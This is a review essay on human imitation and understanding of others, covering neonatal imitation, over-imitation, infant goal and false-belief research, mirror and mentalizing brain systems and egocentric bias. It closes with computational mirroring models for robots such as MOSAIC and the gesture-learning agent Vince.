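The main evidence against Cook and colleagues' account comes from newborns. Since the late 1970s, researchers have reported that babies a few weeks old or younger copy adults who stick out their tongues or open their mouths. Babies this young have had little chance to learn what their own faces are doing. Cook and colleagues accept that sound evidence of mirror neuron activity in newborns would contradict their account, so the case against it depends heavily on whether these reports are right.

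Cook and colleagues think babies are not born able to imitate. In the studies they cite, sticking out the tongue is the only gesture for which positive results clearly outnumber negative ones. Babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and lively music, so the apparent copying could be a sign of excitement. Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, showed babies a variety of gestures at four ages and found that the babies were as likely to respond with a different gesture as with the same one.

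Meltzoff, Murray and colleagues, in *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, disputed this result and argued that there is evidence that babies copy tongue movements. Nagy, Pilling and colleagues (2019), in *Positive evidence for neonatal imitation*, went frame by frame through recordings of 42 babies up to three days old. They reported that the babies copied head tilts and two- and three-finger gestures, as well as the tongue movement. If this finding holds up, it is harder to dismiss, because excitement would not explain why a baby's gesture matched the one it saw.

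*Does Neonatal Imitation Exist?* combined 336 results from 33 groups of newborns. On average, the babies did copy, with a fairly large effect of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But the results varied widely between studies, and none of 13 differences in method explained why. This makes the average hard to trust, particularly because positive results are easier to publish, so it is still unclear whether newborns copy. Even if they do, the evidence covers only a handful of gestures, and most of what people can copy would still need another explanation.

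Some researchers combine the two theories. One proposal is that babies have an inborn tendency to watch their own moving hands, and that they learn the match from this experience. Michael Arbib and colleagues suggest instead that evolution produced a special kind of learning for actions. A third proposal is that people learn the match for hands, but that the match for faces is largely inborn. Oberman, Hubbard and McCleery (2014), replying to Cook and colleagues, also argued that associative learning is not enough by itself.

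The first of these hybrids is plausible and differs little from the associative account, since people still learn to match what they see to what they do by experiencing the two together. There is less reason to believe in a special kind of learning. In an experiment by Press and colleagues, people spent about 50 minutes opening and closing their hands in time with a robotic pincer. Before this training, the pincer prompted less involuntary copying than a human hand did, but a day later it prompted just as much. We would not expect learning that evolved specially for hands to extend so easily to a machine. The third proposal implies that training should change the match for faces less than the match for hands, but Cook and colleagues knew of no direct test of this.

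### What people choose to copy

A link between seeing and doing explains how Anna can copy Ben, but not which of his actions she will copy. That depends partly on what kind of copying she is doing.

Seeing a movement makes it easier to perform the same movement and harder to perform a different one, an involuntary effect called automatic imitation. For example, people are slower to open a hand on a signal if they see another hand closing. People usually control this tendency to imitate. Brass and colleagues found that when people had to make one movement while watching a different one, activity rose in the middle of the frontal lobes and in the right temporoparietal junction. These regions overlap with the mentalizing network, which suggests that controlling one's own mirroring may use some of the same brain processes as thinking about other people.

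Anna also copies people on purpose. Say Ben taps the rim of his cup twice, lifts it with two fingers through the handle, and drinks. Anna copies his movement if she lifts her own cup with the same grip. If she wraps her whole hand around the cup to drink, she copies his goal by other means. If she also taps the rim, although she can see that tapping achieves nothing, psychologists call it over-imitation.

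Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, separated the goal of an action from its movements by showing some toddlers an adult who repeatedly failed to complete it. Forty 18-month-olds saw five unfamiliar objects, including a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. One group saw the adult pull it apart, and a second saw the adult try three times, with a hand slipping off the end each time. A third group saw the adult handle the objects without trying to do anything in particular, and a fourth saw no demonstration.

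Children who had seen only failures performed the intended acts in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen the acts succeed, and 20% and 24% for the other two groups. They also did not need trial and error. They took about five seconds to produce the act, compared with four for those who had seen it done, a difference that could easily be chance. The children who had seen only failures could not simply have been copying a movement, because they had never seen the successful one.

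Yet toddlers of the same age did copy movements when they saw no other purpose in them. After watching the adult handle the objects aimlessly, nine out of ten children copied at least one of the movements, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards. Only 2 of the 30 children in the other groups did so.

In a second experiment, 60% of toddlers pulled the dumbbell apart after seeing a person try and fail, but only 10% did after seeing a mechanical device with pincers make much the same slipping movements. Meltzoff concluded that toddlers attribute goals to people but not to objects. The experiment doesn't rule out that they were just less inclined to copy a machine, because none of them saw the device succeed.

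The evidence that younger infants consider an adult's reasons is less secure. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) had an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of 14-month-olds later used their own foreheads, compared with 21% when she was using her hands to hold a blanket around herself. The researchers reasoned that an adult must have had some reason to use her head if her hands were free, but no choice if they were full. Infants in both conditions also used their hands, so those who used their foreheads did so in addition to the more obvious method.

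Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, obtained nearly the same result. They then gave infants five minutes to get used to the adult wrapped in the blanket before the demonstration. Her hands were still full, but 11 of 15 infants used their heads, compared with 4 of 14 when the blanket was new. The new blanket had probably distracted the infants from what the adult was doing. A converse test, in which the adult's hands were free but two red smiley faces stood on the table, gave a less clear result. Eight of 15 infants used their heads, which did not differ reliably from either of the original conditions.

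Paulus and colleagues suggested instead that infants may find the movement easier to match when the adult's hands are on the table, because infants put their own hands there to steady themselves when they lean forward. This explanation fits their own results, although Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that others do too. The explanation does not fit the results from infants who got used to the blanket, because they could not see the adult's hands.

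Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues tested 63 children and found no reliable difference in copying between visible and covered hands (*Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act*, 2017). But the adults demonstrating the act did not pretend to be cold, which may have made the reason for the blanket less obvious. Király and colleagues found the difference again, mainly when the adult looked at the infant and spoke. Infants therefore sometimes copy selectively in this task, but it remains doubtful that they do so by judging whether the adult's method was sensible.

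Older children can copy even steps they don't need. Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, first trained children aged three to five to spot useless steps. For example, the children learned to say that an adult didn't need to stroke a plastic jar with a feather before taking a toy out of it. Medical Xpress' *Humans appear hardwired to learn by 'over-imitation'* (2007) explains that the aim was to teach them that the adult was unreliable. The children then watched an adult use needless steps to get a toy turtle out of a box, and they often copied those steps on their own turn. They did so even when they were under time pressure or had been told to copy only what was necessary.

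Horner and Whiten showed chimpanzees and children how to get a reward out of a box, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both often copied every step. When it was transparent and they could see which steps did nothing, the chimpanzees left those steps out, but the children still copied them.

Lyons and colleagues think that children who see an adult do something to an object on purpose automatically assume the action is part of how the object works. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe other explanations. Children may think everyone ought to do the task that way, or they may copy everything at first and drop the unnecessary steps later. The last explanation fits poorly with *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* (Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton, 2014), which found that over-imitation, the copying of unnecessary steps, increased between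 the ages of five and eight. This happened even with familiar objects, which the children had little need to figure out. Older children also over-imitated more after watching someone in person than on video.

Adults over-imitate too. For *Social Learning in the Real-World* (2016), Whiten, Allan and colleagues disguised a puzzle box as an exhibit at Edinburgh Zoo. An actor posing as a visitor opened it using some unnecessary steps. Most of the children and adults who watched the actor copied all of those steps, though they did not know they were in an experiment and nobody was teaching them. A wish to please a teacher or an experimenter can't fully explain over-imitation.

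According to the leading explanations, over-imitation involves a judgement about the other person's purpose, even though it looks like copying without judgement. Children copy the useless step because they take it to be deliberate, and infer either that it must do something or that it is the proper way to proceed. The toddlers who watched a hand slip off a dumbbell made a similar judgement, but they left the slip out because they treated it as no part of what the adult was trying to do. Children can learn the movements for either response by association, but to distinguish a slip from a necessary step or a custom, they also need some idea of what the other person is trying to do.

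## How do people work out others' goals and beliefs?

People can tell a slip from a purposeful step by asking whether the movement makes sense as a means to a goal. If Ben's hand curves around the coffee pot on its way to his cup, Anna infers that he is avoiding the pot. If his hand took the same curve across an empty table, she would wonder why. She assumes that people act efficiently, pursuing their goals with as little effort as the situation allows.

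### Infants expect efficient action

*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) tested whether one-year-olds make this assumption. The infants watched an animation of a small circle jumping over a block to reach a large circle. The researchers replayed it until the infants lost interest, then removed the block and showed two new versions. In one, the small circle made the same jump, which was now unnecessary. In the other, it went straight to the large circle.

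Gergely and colleagues showed infants a circle jumping over a block in its path. They then removed the block and showed the infants the same jump and a straight path. Infants tend to look longer at things they do not expect, and these infants looked longer at the jump. If they had learned only what the movement looked like, the straight path should have held their attention longer, because it was new. A comparison group had first seen the same jump with the block off to one side, out of the way. These infants looked about equally long at both versions, so the jump was not simply more interesting to watch. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the first group interpreted the jump as a means to a goal and expected the circle to go straight there once the way was clear.

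Gergely and Csibra later described this reasoning as a link between a goal, an action and the physical constraints on that action. An observer who knows any two can work out the third. If Anna knows that Ben wants the cup and sees that the pot is in his way, she can predict how he will reach. If she sees him reach around the pot towards the cup, she can infer that he wants the cup. If she knows he wants the cup but sees him reach for it indirectly, she can infer that something she can't see is in his way.

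Mirroring alone cannot easily explain the infants' expectation, since one-year-olds cannot jump and the circle had no body to match to theirs. The infants did not need to mentalize either, because they could compare the jump with the block that was really there without considering what the circle believed about it.

An efficient route can reduce danger as well as distance. Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) found in *Dangerous Ground* that one-year-olds are sensitive to danger in other agents' plans.

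### From goals to beliefs

Children start to pass the spoken false-belief task at about age four. *Actions do not speak louder than words* describes this success as highly robust, because children start to pass many superficially different tasks at around the same time, and those who pass one tend to pass the others. The content of the belief seems to matter little. In *Preschoolers represent others false beliefs about emotions* (2021), 160 children aged three to five improved in parallel at tracking false beliefs about where an object was and about how someone felt.

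The standard task may still make children look less able than they are, because it puts them in an odd conversation about an absent, mistaken person with an experimenter who knows the truth. In *Three-year-old children understand the false beliefs of their partner*, Köymen, Green and colleagues (2026) instead had 84 three-year-olds decide with a partner which box held a toy. The children told the partner where the toy was, and gave reasons, more often when the partner had a false belief than a true one. This suggests that three-year-olds can use what a partner thinks when it matters to a shared decision. They may not need the idea of a false belief to do so, because it might be enough to notice that the partner had missed something.

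### The dispute over infants

The evidence for much earlier belief tracking comes from nonverbal tasks. In 2005, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when someone searched for a toy in a place that did not match the person's belief about its location, even when that belief was false. Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra measured anticipatory looking (where a viewer looks just before someone acts) and reported that 25-month-olds looked towards the place where a person falsely believed an object to be. Other laboratories then reported similar results in infants, adults and apes, and some researchers concluded that a basic form of mentalizing develops years before children can pass the spoken task.

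Many attempts to repeat these experiments have failed. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, could not reproduce the result of Southgate and colleagues in 48 two- to three-year-olds, or in a second, more tightly controlled experiment with 78 children aged 25 months. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children using the original films, with two of the original researchers on the team. Even when the children did not have to consider anyone's beliefs, only about half looked to the right place in advance. The method had therefore failed, because if a child does not anticipate a simple reach, their gaze cannot show what they think the person believes.

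ManyBabies 2, a collaboration that includes researchers from both the successful and the failed experiments, therefore began with an easier question. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis et al., 2025) tested whether viewers distinguish someone who knows where something is from someone who does not. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) gives the full report. The team tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months in 37 laboratories, and 703 adults in 34. Participants watched an animated chaser follow another character through a tunnel with two exits. Before the test, the chaser either saw where the other character went or did not. While the chaser was inside the tunnel, the researchers recorded for four seconds which exit each viewer looked at.

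Adults' gaze differed clearly depending on what the chaser knew. Toddlers' gaze did not differ as predicted, although toddlers in pilot studies had correctly anticipated where the chaser would come out. This is puzzling because experiments in which children talk or play with an adult suggest that toddlers take account of what other people have seen. Either toddlers do not spontaneously use this understanding to predict actions, or something about the task stopped them from showing it.

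The result weakens the evidence that infants can track false beliefs, though it does not show that they can't, since the chaser never held a false belief. If this method cannot detect toddlers' grasp of ignorance, it is unlikely to reliably measure their grasp of false belief. More participants may not help much. In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) review a decade of ManyBabies projects and conclude that infant research methods have limitations that larger samples alone cannot fix.

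Even the results that replicate might not show that children track beliefs. In *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?*, Barone, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) raise the possibility that children track only what a person has or hasn't seen. A toddler who noticed that Ben was out of the room when Anna drank his coffee might expect him to make a mistake, without representing his belief that the cup is full. According to Zimmer, some researchers think the findings that replicate come from tasks children can solve in this simpler way.

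Defenders of early belief tracking can reply that the tasks gave infants little reason to care what others believed. Woo (2022), in *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs*, accepts that the evidence is fragile, but points out that in most experiments a stranger looks for an object for their own benefit. Beliefs matter more when one person's actions affect another. Throwing away a bag with someone's lunch in it is cruel if you know what is inside, but an honest mistake if you think the bag is empty. The three-year-olds who helped a mistaken partner fit this argument, but they were at least a year older than the infants whose belief tracking is disputed. The evidence that infants read goals is much better than the evidence that they read beliefs.

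### How two brain systems divide the work

Adults' brains also seem to process visible actions differently from beliefs, which can't be seen. *Understanding others' actions and goals by mirror and mentalizing systems* (Van Overwalle and Baetens, 2009) combined more than 200 brain-imaging studies and found that the mirror system and the mentalizing network were rarely active at the same time. The mirror system responded when people saw a body in motion, while the mentalizing network responded when they had to work out intentions without seeing movement, for example from a written story.

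Which system is active depends on the observer's task as well as on what they see. Several groups, including De Lange, Spronk and colleagues (2008) in *Complementary systems for understanding action intentions*, found the mentalizing network active when they told people to attend to an actor's intention. Strange actions can also activate it. Watching Ben grip his cup would mainly engage Anna's mirror system, but if he then put it in his pocket, she would probably start to mentalize.

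Some of the separation between mirroring and mentalizing comes from how the experiments are designed. Zaki and Ochsner (2013), in *Neural sources of empathy*, point out that researchers studying mirroring typically show a face or a hand without context and ask nothing about what the person thinks, while researchers studying mentalizing typically provide plenty of context and ask mainly about the person's thoughts. Each kind of task suits one system, so it is unsurprising that the other shows little activity. Schurz (2020) also notes that the brain areas that respond vary substantially with the type of task.

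However, the systems sometimes seem to compete. Suppose you see someone crying who you know has just won an Olympic gold medal. You could judge their mood from the tears or from the medal. Zaki and colleagues found that when such cues conflicted and people relied on the visible expression, activity rose in areas for sharing others' experiences, which include the mirror system, and fell in the mentalizing network. When people relied on the context, the pattern reversed.

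Arioli, Cattaneo and colleagues (2023), in *Relational vs representational social cognitive processing*, divided social understanding differently. To understand that Ben wrongly thinks the cup is full, Anna has to represent his belief (representational processing) and register that it conflicts with her own (relational processing). Actions also require both, as when Anna lifts her hand while watching Ben lower his. For each kind of processing, the researchers combined brain scans from different experiments and looked for places where the results converged.

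| What people had to do | Comparison | Experiments (people) | Main areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Represent a belief | Beliefs against physical facts | 34 (769) | Temporoparietal junction on both sides, medial prefrontal cortex, precuneus, temporal lobes |
| Register a conflict of beliefs | False beliefs against true beliefs | 17 (323) | Left temporoparietal junction, left parietal cortex, medial frontal cortex |
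| Represent an action | A human action against none | 52 (933) | Visual, temporal and parietal areas |
| Register a conflict of actions | Seeing a different action from one's own against seeing the same one | 15 (308) | Medial frontal cortex, left parietal cortex up to the temporoparietal junction, right insula |

Both kinds of conflict engaged an area towards the back of the medial frontal cortex, which may suppress whichever representation interferes. Arioli and colleagues also concluded that the temporoparietal junction helps distinguish self from other, with the left side doing this for beliefs and the right side for actions. This would fit Brass and colleagues' finding that the right junction is active when people stop themselves from copying a movement.

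The evidence for a division between left and right is weak. The main analysis of conflicting actions identified only the left junction, and the right one appeared only when the researchers compared that analysis with others. The main analysis also drew on just 15 experiments, below the recommended minimum of 17. The comparisons don't fully separate representation from conflict either, because many of the experiments on representing beliefs used false beliefs, which also presented participants with a conflict. So when researchers compare false-belief stories with true-belief stories, the extra activity may come from the mismatch with the participant's own view rather than from thinking about a mind.

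### When both systems are active

Van Overwalle and Baetens worked mostly from experiments that showed one person at a time. In *Recruitment of Both the Mirror and the Mentalizing Networks*, Centelles, Assaiante and colleagues (2011) scanned 14 adults who watched two people, each shown as 20 moving points of light. In half of the three-second clips the pair interacted. For example, one pointed something out on the ground and the other came closer. In the rest they made unrelated movements side by side. Viewers told the two kinds of clip apart more than 95% of the time, and both the mirror and mentalizing networks were more active during the interactions.

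Centelles and colleagues propose that the mirror system and the mentalizing network are active together when body movement alone has to convey a social intention. The mirror system would then process the movements, and the mentalizing network would process their social meaning. But the unrelated movements used for comparison, such as raising a leg or bending sideways, had no goal, so the difference in activity might reflect purposeful action rather than interaction. They also could not rule out that viewers paid more attention to the interactions.

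Ciaramidaro, Becchio and colleagues, in *Do you mean me?*, used better-matched actions. Their 23 volunteers watched an actor pick up an everyday object, such as a cup or a book, and then either show or offer it to someone, or just move it or look at it. The actor faced either the camera or a person out of shot. The volunteers' only task was to press a button when the actor was a woman, so they weren't asked to think about intentions. Both the mentalizing and mirror systems were more active when the actor was communicating.

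When the actor offered the object to the viewer rather than to the unseen person, activity rose further in the premotor and medial prefrontal cortex. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex also became more closely linked to activity in mirror areas. Ciaramidaro and colleagues therefore propose that the mentalizing and mirror systems work together to decode communicative intentions, and do so more closely when the viewer is addressed. However, the actor looked into the camera only when communicating with the viewer, so direct gaze could account for some of the increase.

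*The Neural Bases of Social Intention Understanding* (Canessa, Alemanno and colleagues, 2012) proposes that the balance between the mirroring and mentalizing systems depends on the goal shared by the people being observed. In the study, 27 people viewed photographs of pairs who were either cooperating, for example to lift a box, or being friendly, for example by shaking hands. Cooperation produced more activity in mirror areas and friendliness produced more in the medial prefrontal cortex, while the right temporoparietal junction responded to both.

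Begliomini, Cavallo and colleagues (2017), in *Potential for social involvement modulates activity*, predicted that the mirror system would respond more to someone walking towards the viewer, because an approaching person is more likely to want something. This held in one mirror area for realistic figures, but the mirror system responded more to figures made of light points when they seemed to walk away. The researchers suggest that a retreating figure made of dots is harder to interpret and so requires more processing in the mirror system. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, so it needs a separate test.

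These experiments cast doubt on the idea that the two systems exclude each other, but they do not establish what makes them operate together. A social scene with visible people seems to help. The other proposed conditions vary with the pictures and tasks each research group chose.

### What scans cannot show, and what single cells add

Like the recordings of mirror neurons, these scans cannot show that an area is needed for understanding anyone. Mirror areas might help Anna work out that Ben is offering her the cup, or they might become active because she is getting ready to take it. The closer link between the systems is also only a correlation, which cannot show whether one system passes information to the other. Researchers also cannot safely infer what an area is doing in a new experiment from its usual role. According to Zaki and Ochsner, the temporoparietal junction also helps direct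 attention, and the medial prefrontal cortex is often active in uncertain decisions that involve no other people.

Arioli and colleagues cite experiments in which stimulating the temporoparietal junction changed how people handled conflicts between self and other, but not how well they represented actions or mental states. These experiments support their account better than their own maps of brain activity do.

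Recordings from single cells show in finer detail what the brain represents, but they cannot establish cause. Ferrucci and colleagues describe cells in the frontal cortex of macaques that respond to another individual's actions, choices or rewards but not to the monkey's own. They propose that these cells underlie mentalizing, as mirror neurons underlie the mirror system. They also warn that a cell that seems to represent a partner's action might only signal that the monkey is keeping still. A cell that tracks a partner's choices also may not represent the partner's beliefs.

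Jamali and colleagues (2021), in *Single-neuronal predictions of others' beliefs in humans*, recorded from individual cells in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of the mentalizing network, while patients answered questions about short stories. Some cells carried information about what a character believed, and the researchers could predict from the cells' activity whether the belief was true or false. This is the most direct evidence so far that individual human cells carry such information.

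### People start from their own point of view

Adults can reason about false beliefs, but they often fail to do so when they should. They tend to assume that others see, know and want the same things they do, an error that psychologists call egocentric bias. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "false consensus effect"*, asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Both those who agreed and those who refused thought that most students would make the same choice as them. The two groups could not both be right, although it is reasonable to treat your own choice as some evidence of what others would choose.

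Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, found the bias in people's actions too. Participants hid an object, such as a roll of tape, in a paper bag. Another person, who did not know what was in the bag, then asked them to move "the tape", meaning a cassette tape that both could see. Most participants tried to move the bag at least once, although they knew the speaker could not mean the roll.

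Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) attribute such errors to a shortcut in *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment*. People begin with their own view and adjust it for what they know about the other person, but they stop as soon as the answer seems plausible. In the experiments, hurrying people made them more egocentric, and paying them for accuracy made them less so. The shortcut saves effort, and it usually works because people in the same place mostly know the same things. Anna and Ben see the same table, so Anna rarely needs to work out Ben's view separately.

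The size of the bias is less certain than its existence. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) told adults about a girl whose violin someone had moved while she was away. Adults who knew exactly where it had gone were less confident that she would look in the original place, if they could think of a reason for her to look in the new one. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014) repeated the test in seven larger experiments and found the same effect, but it was considerably smaller.

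Holding someone else's view in mind also takes effort. Lin, Keysar and Epley (2010), in *Reflexively mindblind*, found that people used a speaker's perspective less well if they had poor working memory or were busy with another task. Another person's perspective can interfere even when it is irrelevant. In an experiment by Samson, Apperly and colleagues (2010), adults counted the discs on the walls of a pictured room. They were slower when a figure standing in the room could see fewer discs than they could, even though they had to report only their own view. Samson and colleagues took this to mean that people work out what others see without trying to. But Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues (2014) found a similar delay when they replaced the figure with an arrow, so the figure may only have drawn people's attention to one side of the room.

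A faithful copy of the human procedure would reproduce these errors. If a robot waiter started from its own record of the table and adjusted it for what Ben had missed, it could run out of time before finishing the adjustment and treat him as if he knew his cup was empty. A robot that kept a separate record of what each person had seen could avoid this mistake. It would still need to account for the bias when predicting people, because Anna may well forget that Ben does not know about the coffee and so not warn him.

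## How can a machine recognise and copy actions with its own motor system?

A robot waiter has to recognise that Ben is reaching for his cup before it can consider what he believes about it. To recognise the reach, engineers who copy mirroring use the same software that moves the robot's own arm.

### Forward and inverse models

To pick up a cup, a robot has to work out which motor commands will bring its hand to the handle. An inverse model, or controller, does this by mapping a desired outcome to the movement that would produce it. A forward model, or predictor, works in the opposite direction, predicting what the robot's sensors will register if the robot carries out a given command.

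*A unifying computational framework for motor control and social interaction* (Wolpert, Doya and Kawato, 2003) describes why the brain might need both. One reason is that the brain takes about a tenth of a second to process what the eyes see, so by the time Anna sees that her hand is off course, the hand has already moved. A forward model gives her brain an estimate of where the hand is now.

Forward models are easier to learn than inverse models, because the learner can compare each prediction with what happened. If Anna is learning an inverse model for throwing darts and her dart lands too far left, she can see the error on the board, but she can't see which muscle commands to change. One solution is to use the forward model to work out which change in the commands would have made the dart land further right.

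### Letting the models compete

The same command can have different results in different situations, so Wolpert and Kawato proposed in 1998 that the brain keeps many controllers, each paired with its own predictor. They called this design MOSAIC, short for "modular selection and identification for control".

Suppose Anna lifts a teapot without knowing whether it is full. She has one predictor and controller for a full pot and another pair for an empty one. As she lifts, both predictors forecast what she will see and feel. If the pot is empty, it leaves the table sooner and rises higher than the full-pot predictor forecast. The empty-pot predictor has the smaller error, so its controller gets more influence over her next motor command.

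Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the same competition could identify someone else's action and then copy it, in three stages:

1. The observer's visual system turns the sight of the actor into a description of the body, such as the angles of the joints.
2. Each of the observer's controllers works out the command it would give to produce the observed movement. This command goes to the paired predictor instead of the muscles, and the predictor forecasts the actor's next position. The pairs that forecast best gain weight.
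3. The observer records which pair had the most weight at each moment, and can copy the action by activating the pairs in that order.

The weight of each pair depends on how wrong its prediction was:

wᵢ = pᵢ · exp(−eᵢ² / 2σ²) / Σₖ pₖ · exp(−eₖ² / 2σ²)

Here *e* is the difference between what a model predicted and what the observer saw. The spread, σ, sets how large an error the observer tolerates, and *p* is the prior, the model's weight before this observation. The exponential is 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the error grows. Dividing by the sum over all models makes the weights add up to 1.

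Say a robot has one pair of models for a precision grip, between finger and thumb, and another for grasping with the whole hand. Ben reaches out, and his hand opens 6 cm. With a spread of 2 cm and equal priors, the calculation goes as follows:

| Model | Prediction | Error | Exponential | Weight after one observation | Weight after a second with the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision grip | 5 cm | 1 cm | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
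| Whole hand | 9 cm | 3 cm | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

The precision grip's first weight is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.32), or about 0.73. The weights 0.73 and 0.27 then become the priors for the second observation. *Mirror neurons and imitation* (Oztop, Kawato and Arbib, 2006) gives the formula without priors and with σ² in place of 2σ². With a spread of 2 cm, this version would give the precision grip a weight of 0.88 after one observation.

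The second step treats the two observations as independent evidence. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, so a robot that updated its weights on every frame would become too confident too quickly. Designers therefore have to choose how often to update the weights.

### What the designs could do

The mirror neuron system (MNS) model, which Oztop and Arbib published in 2002, is a neural network that classifies grasps and has no competing predictors. It is closely based on the macaque brain, with layers that represent the inferior parietal area 7b and the premotor area F5.

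The network learns from the model's own grasps, using a description of how the hand moves relative to the object to identify the command that produced the grasp. The description doesn't depend on whose hand it is, so the network can then classify other people's grasps. This resembles Cook and colleagues' proposal about babies watching their own hands, and it wouldn't work for facial expressions either.

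Oztop and colleagues report that in simulations the network often identified the grasp well before the hand reached the object. In one test the hand opened wide to fit around a long object, then closed into a precision grip. The unit for whole-hand grasps was more active at first, and the precision unit overtook it only towards the end. The simulations also produced predictions that researchers could test in monkeys, such as a sharp fall in activity when the hand moves at a constant speed, which real hands do not do. But MNS assumes that the ability to grasp already exists, so it models recognition and not copying.

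A later model by Oztop, Wolpert and Kawato uses the controller itself to infer why someone is grasping. One simulated agent grasped a virtual hammer to hold it, drive in a nail or pry one out, and each purpose required a different alignment of hand and hammer. A second agent tested each purpose by running its own grasping software without moving and comparing the simulated grasp with the one it saw. It identified the right purpose before the movement was half finished. This supports the idea that an observer can infer some intentions from small differences in movement, but the agent had only three purposes to choose from, and each had a distinct grasp.

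There is less evidence that MOSAIC can imitate. Wolpert and colleagues mention preliminary simulations in which it learned to swing a jointed stick up to the vertical by watching successful attempts. They also describe a version with several layers. The lowest layer handles elements of movement, the middle layers sequences, and the top layer goals and intentions, with the upper layers setting the priors for those below. In simulations, this version learned to control several objects, but they had not yet simulated how it would understand another person's actions.

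The layered version was expected to copy an action's goal if that goal was in its own repertoire, and otherwise to copy only the movements. Meltzoff's toddlers behaved somewhat like this, completing failed acts but copying aimless movements.

A single recurrent network can store several behaviours, so a robot doesn't need a separate module for each action. In the network built by Jun Tani and colleagues, a short list of numbers selects each behaviour. The network uses these numbers to perform the behaviour, and it recognises a behaviour by adjusting the numbers until its predictions match what the robot sees. A humanoid robot learned and imitated actions this way.

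### An agent that learns to wave

Sadeghipour and Kopp (2010), in *Embodied Gesture Processing*, tested a mirroring model on people's gestures. Their virtual character, Vince, watched a person through a depth camera, which measures distance as well as recording an image, and tracked the positions of the person's wrists. The model stores gestures at three levels:

- A motor command is one stroke of the wrist, such as raising the hand. It can be straight, curved or S-shaped.
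- A motor program is one whole performance, such as raising the right hand, swinging it from side to side and lowering it.
- A motor schema groups different performances of the same gesture, such as waving with the arm close to the body and waving with it stretched out.

As the person moves, each level predicts what will come next. At the lowest level, the model predicts where the wrist will be and updates the weight of each stroke much as in the grip example. The stroke weights feed into the program weights, which feed into the schema weights. Information also flows downwards, so once waving seems likely, the model predicts the strokes that make up a wave.

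Vince started without knowing any gestures and learned them through an imitation game. A person performed a gesture, and Vince either named and imitated it or asked what it was called. Vince learned four gestures from one demonstration each: two ways of waving, a circle, and a gesture for a flat surface. When the person waved again, the model at first rated the circle as more likely because the two gestures start alike. The correct wave became more likely than the circle after 3.5 seconds, and the model was reliably right from about 4 seconds. When information also flowed downwards, the model recognised the wave about 2.5 seconds sooner.

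Using the same store for watching and acting had side effects that resemble human behaviour. Vince would normally use the kind of wave it had seen more often, but it used the other kind if it had just seen someone wave that way. It also recognised a wave about 2 seconds sooner if it had just made a similar one itself.

The demonstration used only a handful of gestures, and Sadeghipour and Kopp do not report how often Vince was right across many people. The gain of 2.5 seconds also came from a favourable case. Vince's repertoire contained two waves and only one of each other gesture, which already biased it towards recognising a wave, and the person did wave. Sadeghipour and Kopp do not report the same comparison for the circle, where this bias would have favoured the wrong gesture and might have slowed Vince down.

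The top level also did less than its name suggests. Vince grouped the two waves together only because the person called both "waving". According to Bielefeld University's project description, *IMoSA*, the team implemented schemas only "to some extent". In *Modeling a social brain for interactive agents*, Kahl and Kopp (2015) later connected the model to a mentalizing system.

### Copying with a different body

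These designs assume that the observer can relate the actor's body to its own. Wolpert and colleagues leave aside the problem of getting joint angles from an image. Yiannis Demiris and colleagues, whose imitation system also pairs controllers with predictors, assume that the demonstrator's joint angles are available.

Vince's software rotates and scales a person's wrist positions to fit Vince's own space, because a person facing Vince has their right hand on Vince's left and may have longer arms. This works because Vince has two arms that move much like a person's. A robot with a single arm on a rail would need a different method.

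MNS and the hammer model describe the hand in relation to the object. If the robot knows how far Ben's fingers are from the handle and how they line up with it, his height and arm length matter much less. This description suits grasping but not waving, which involves no object.

Sometimes the robot should copy the outcome and ignore the movement. Oztop, Kawato and Arbib (2013), in *Mirror neurons*, imagine a person tipping over a vase by pushing a lever, while an observer can only pull the lever. To get the same result, the observer has to make the opposite movement, so a system that matched movements would fail. Some mirror neurons seem to follow outcomes. Umiltà and colleagues trained macaques to use pliers that opened when the monkey squeezed them, and found that mirror neurons tracked the tips of the pliers rather than the hand.

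A robot that can follow the same path as a person's arm usually can't use the same forces. The robot can't tell how hard Ben's muscles worked by watching him lift a cup, and its arm may be much heavier than his. The mirror designs handle this fairly naturally, because the robot's controller works out the forces for its own arm.

### Robots that learn from human video

Most current robots that learn by imitation have no explicit mirror mechanism. Engineers often train a single large neural network on recordings of a person operating the robot by remote control. The recordings pair each camera image with the command the robot received, and the network learns to produce the command from the image. The correspondence problem hardly arises, because the demonstrations already use the robot's body.

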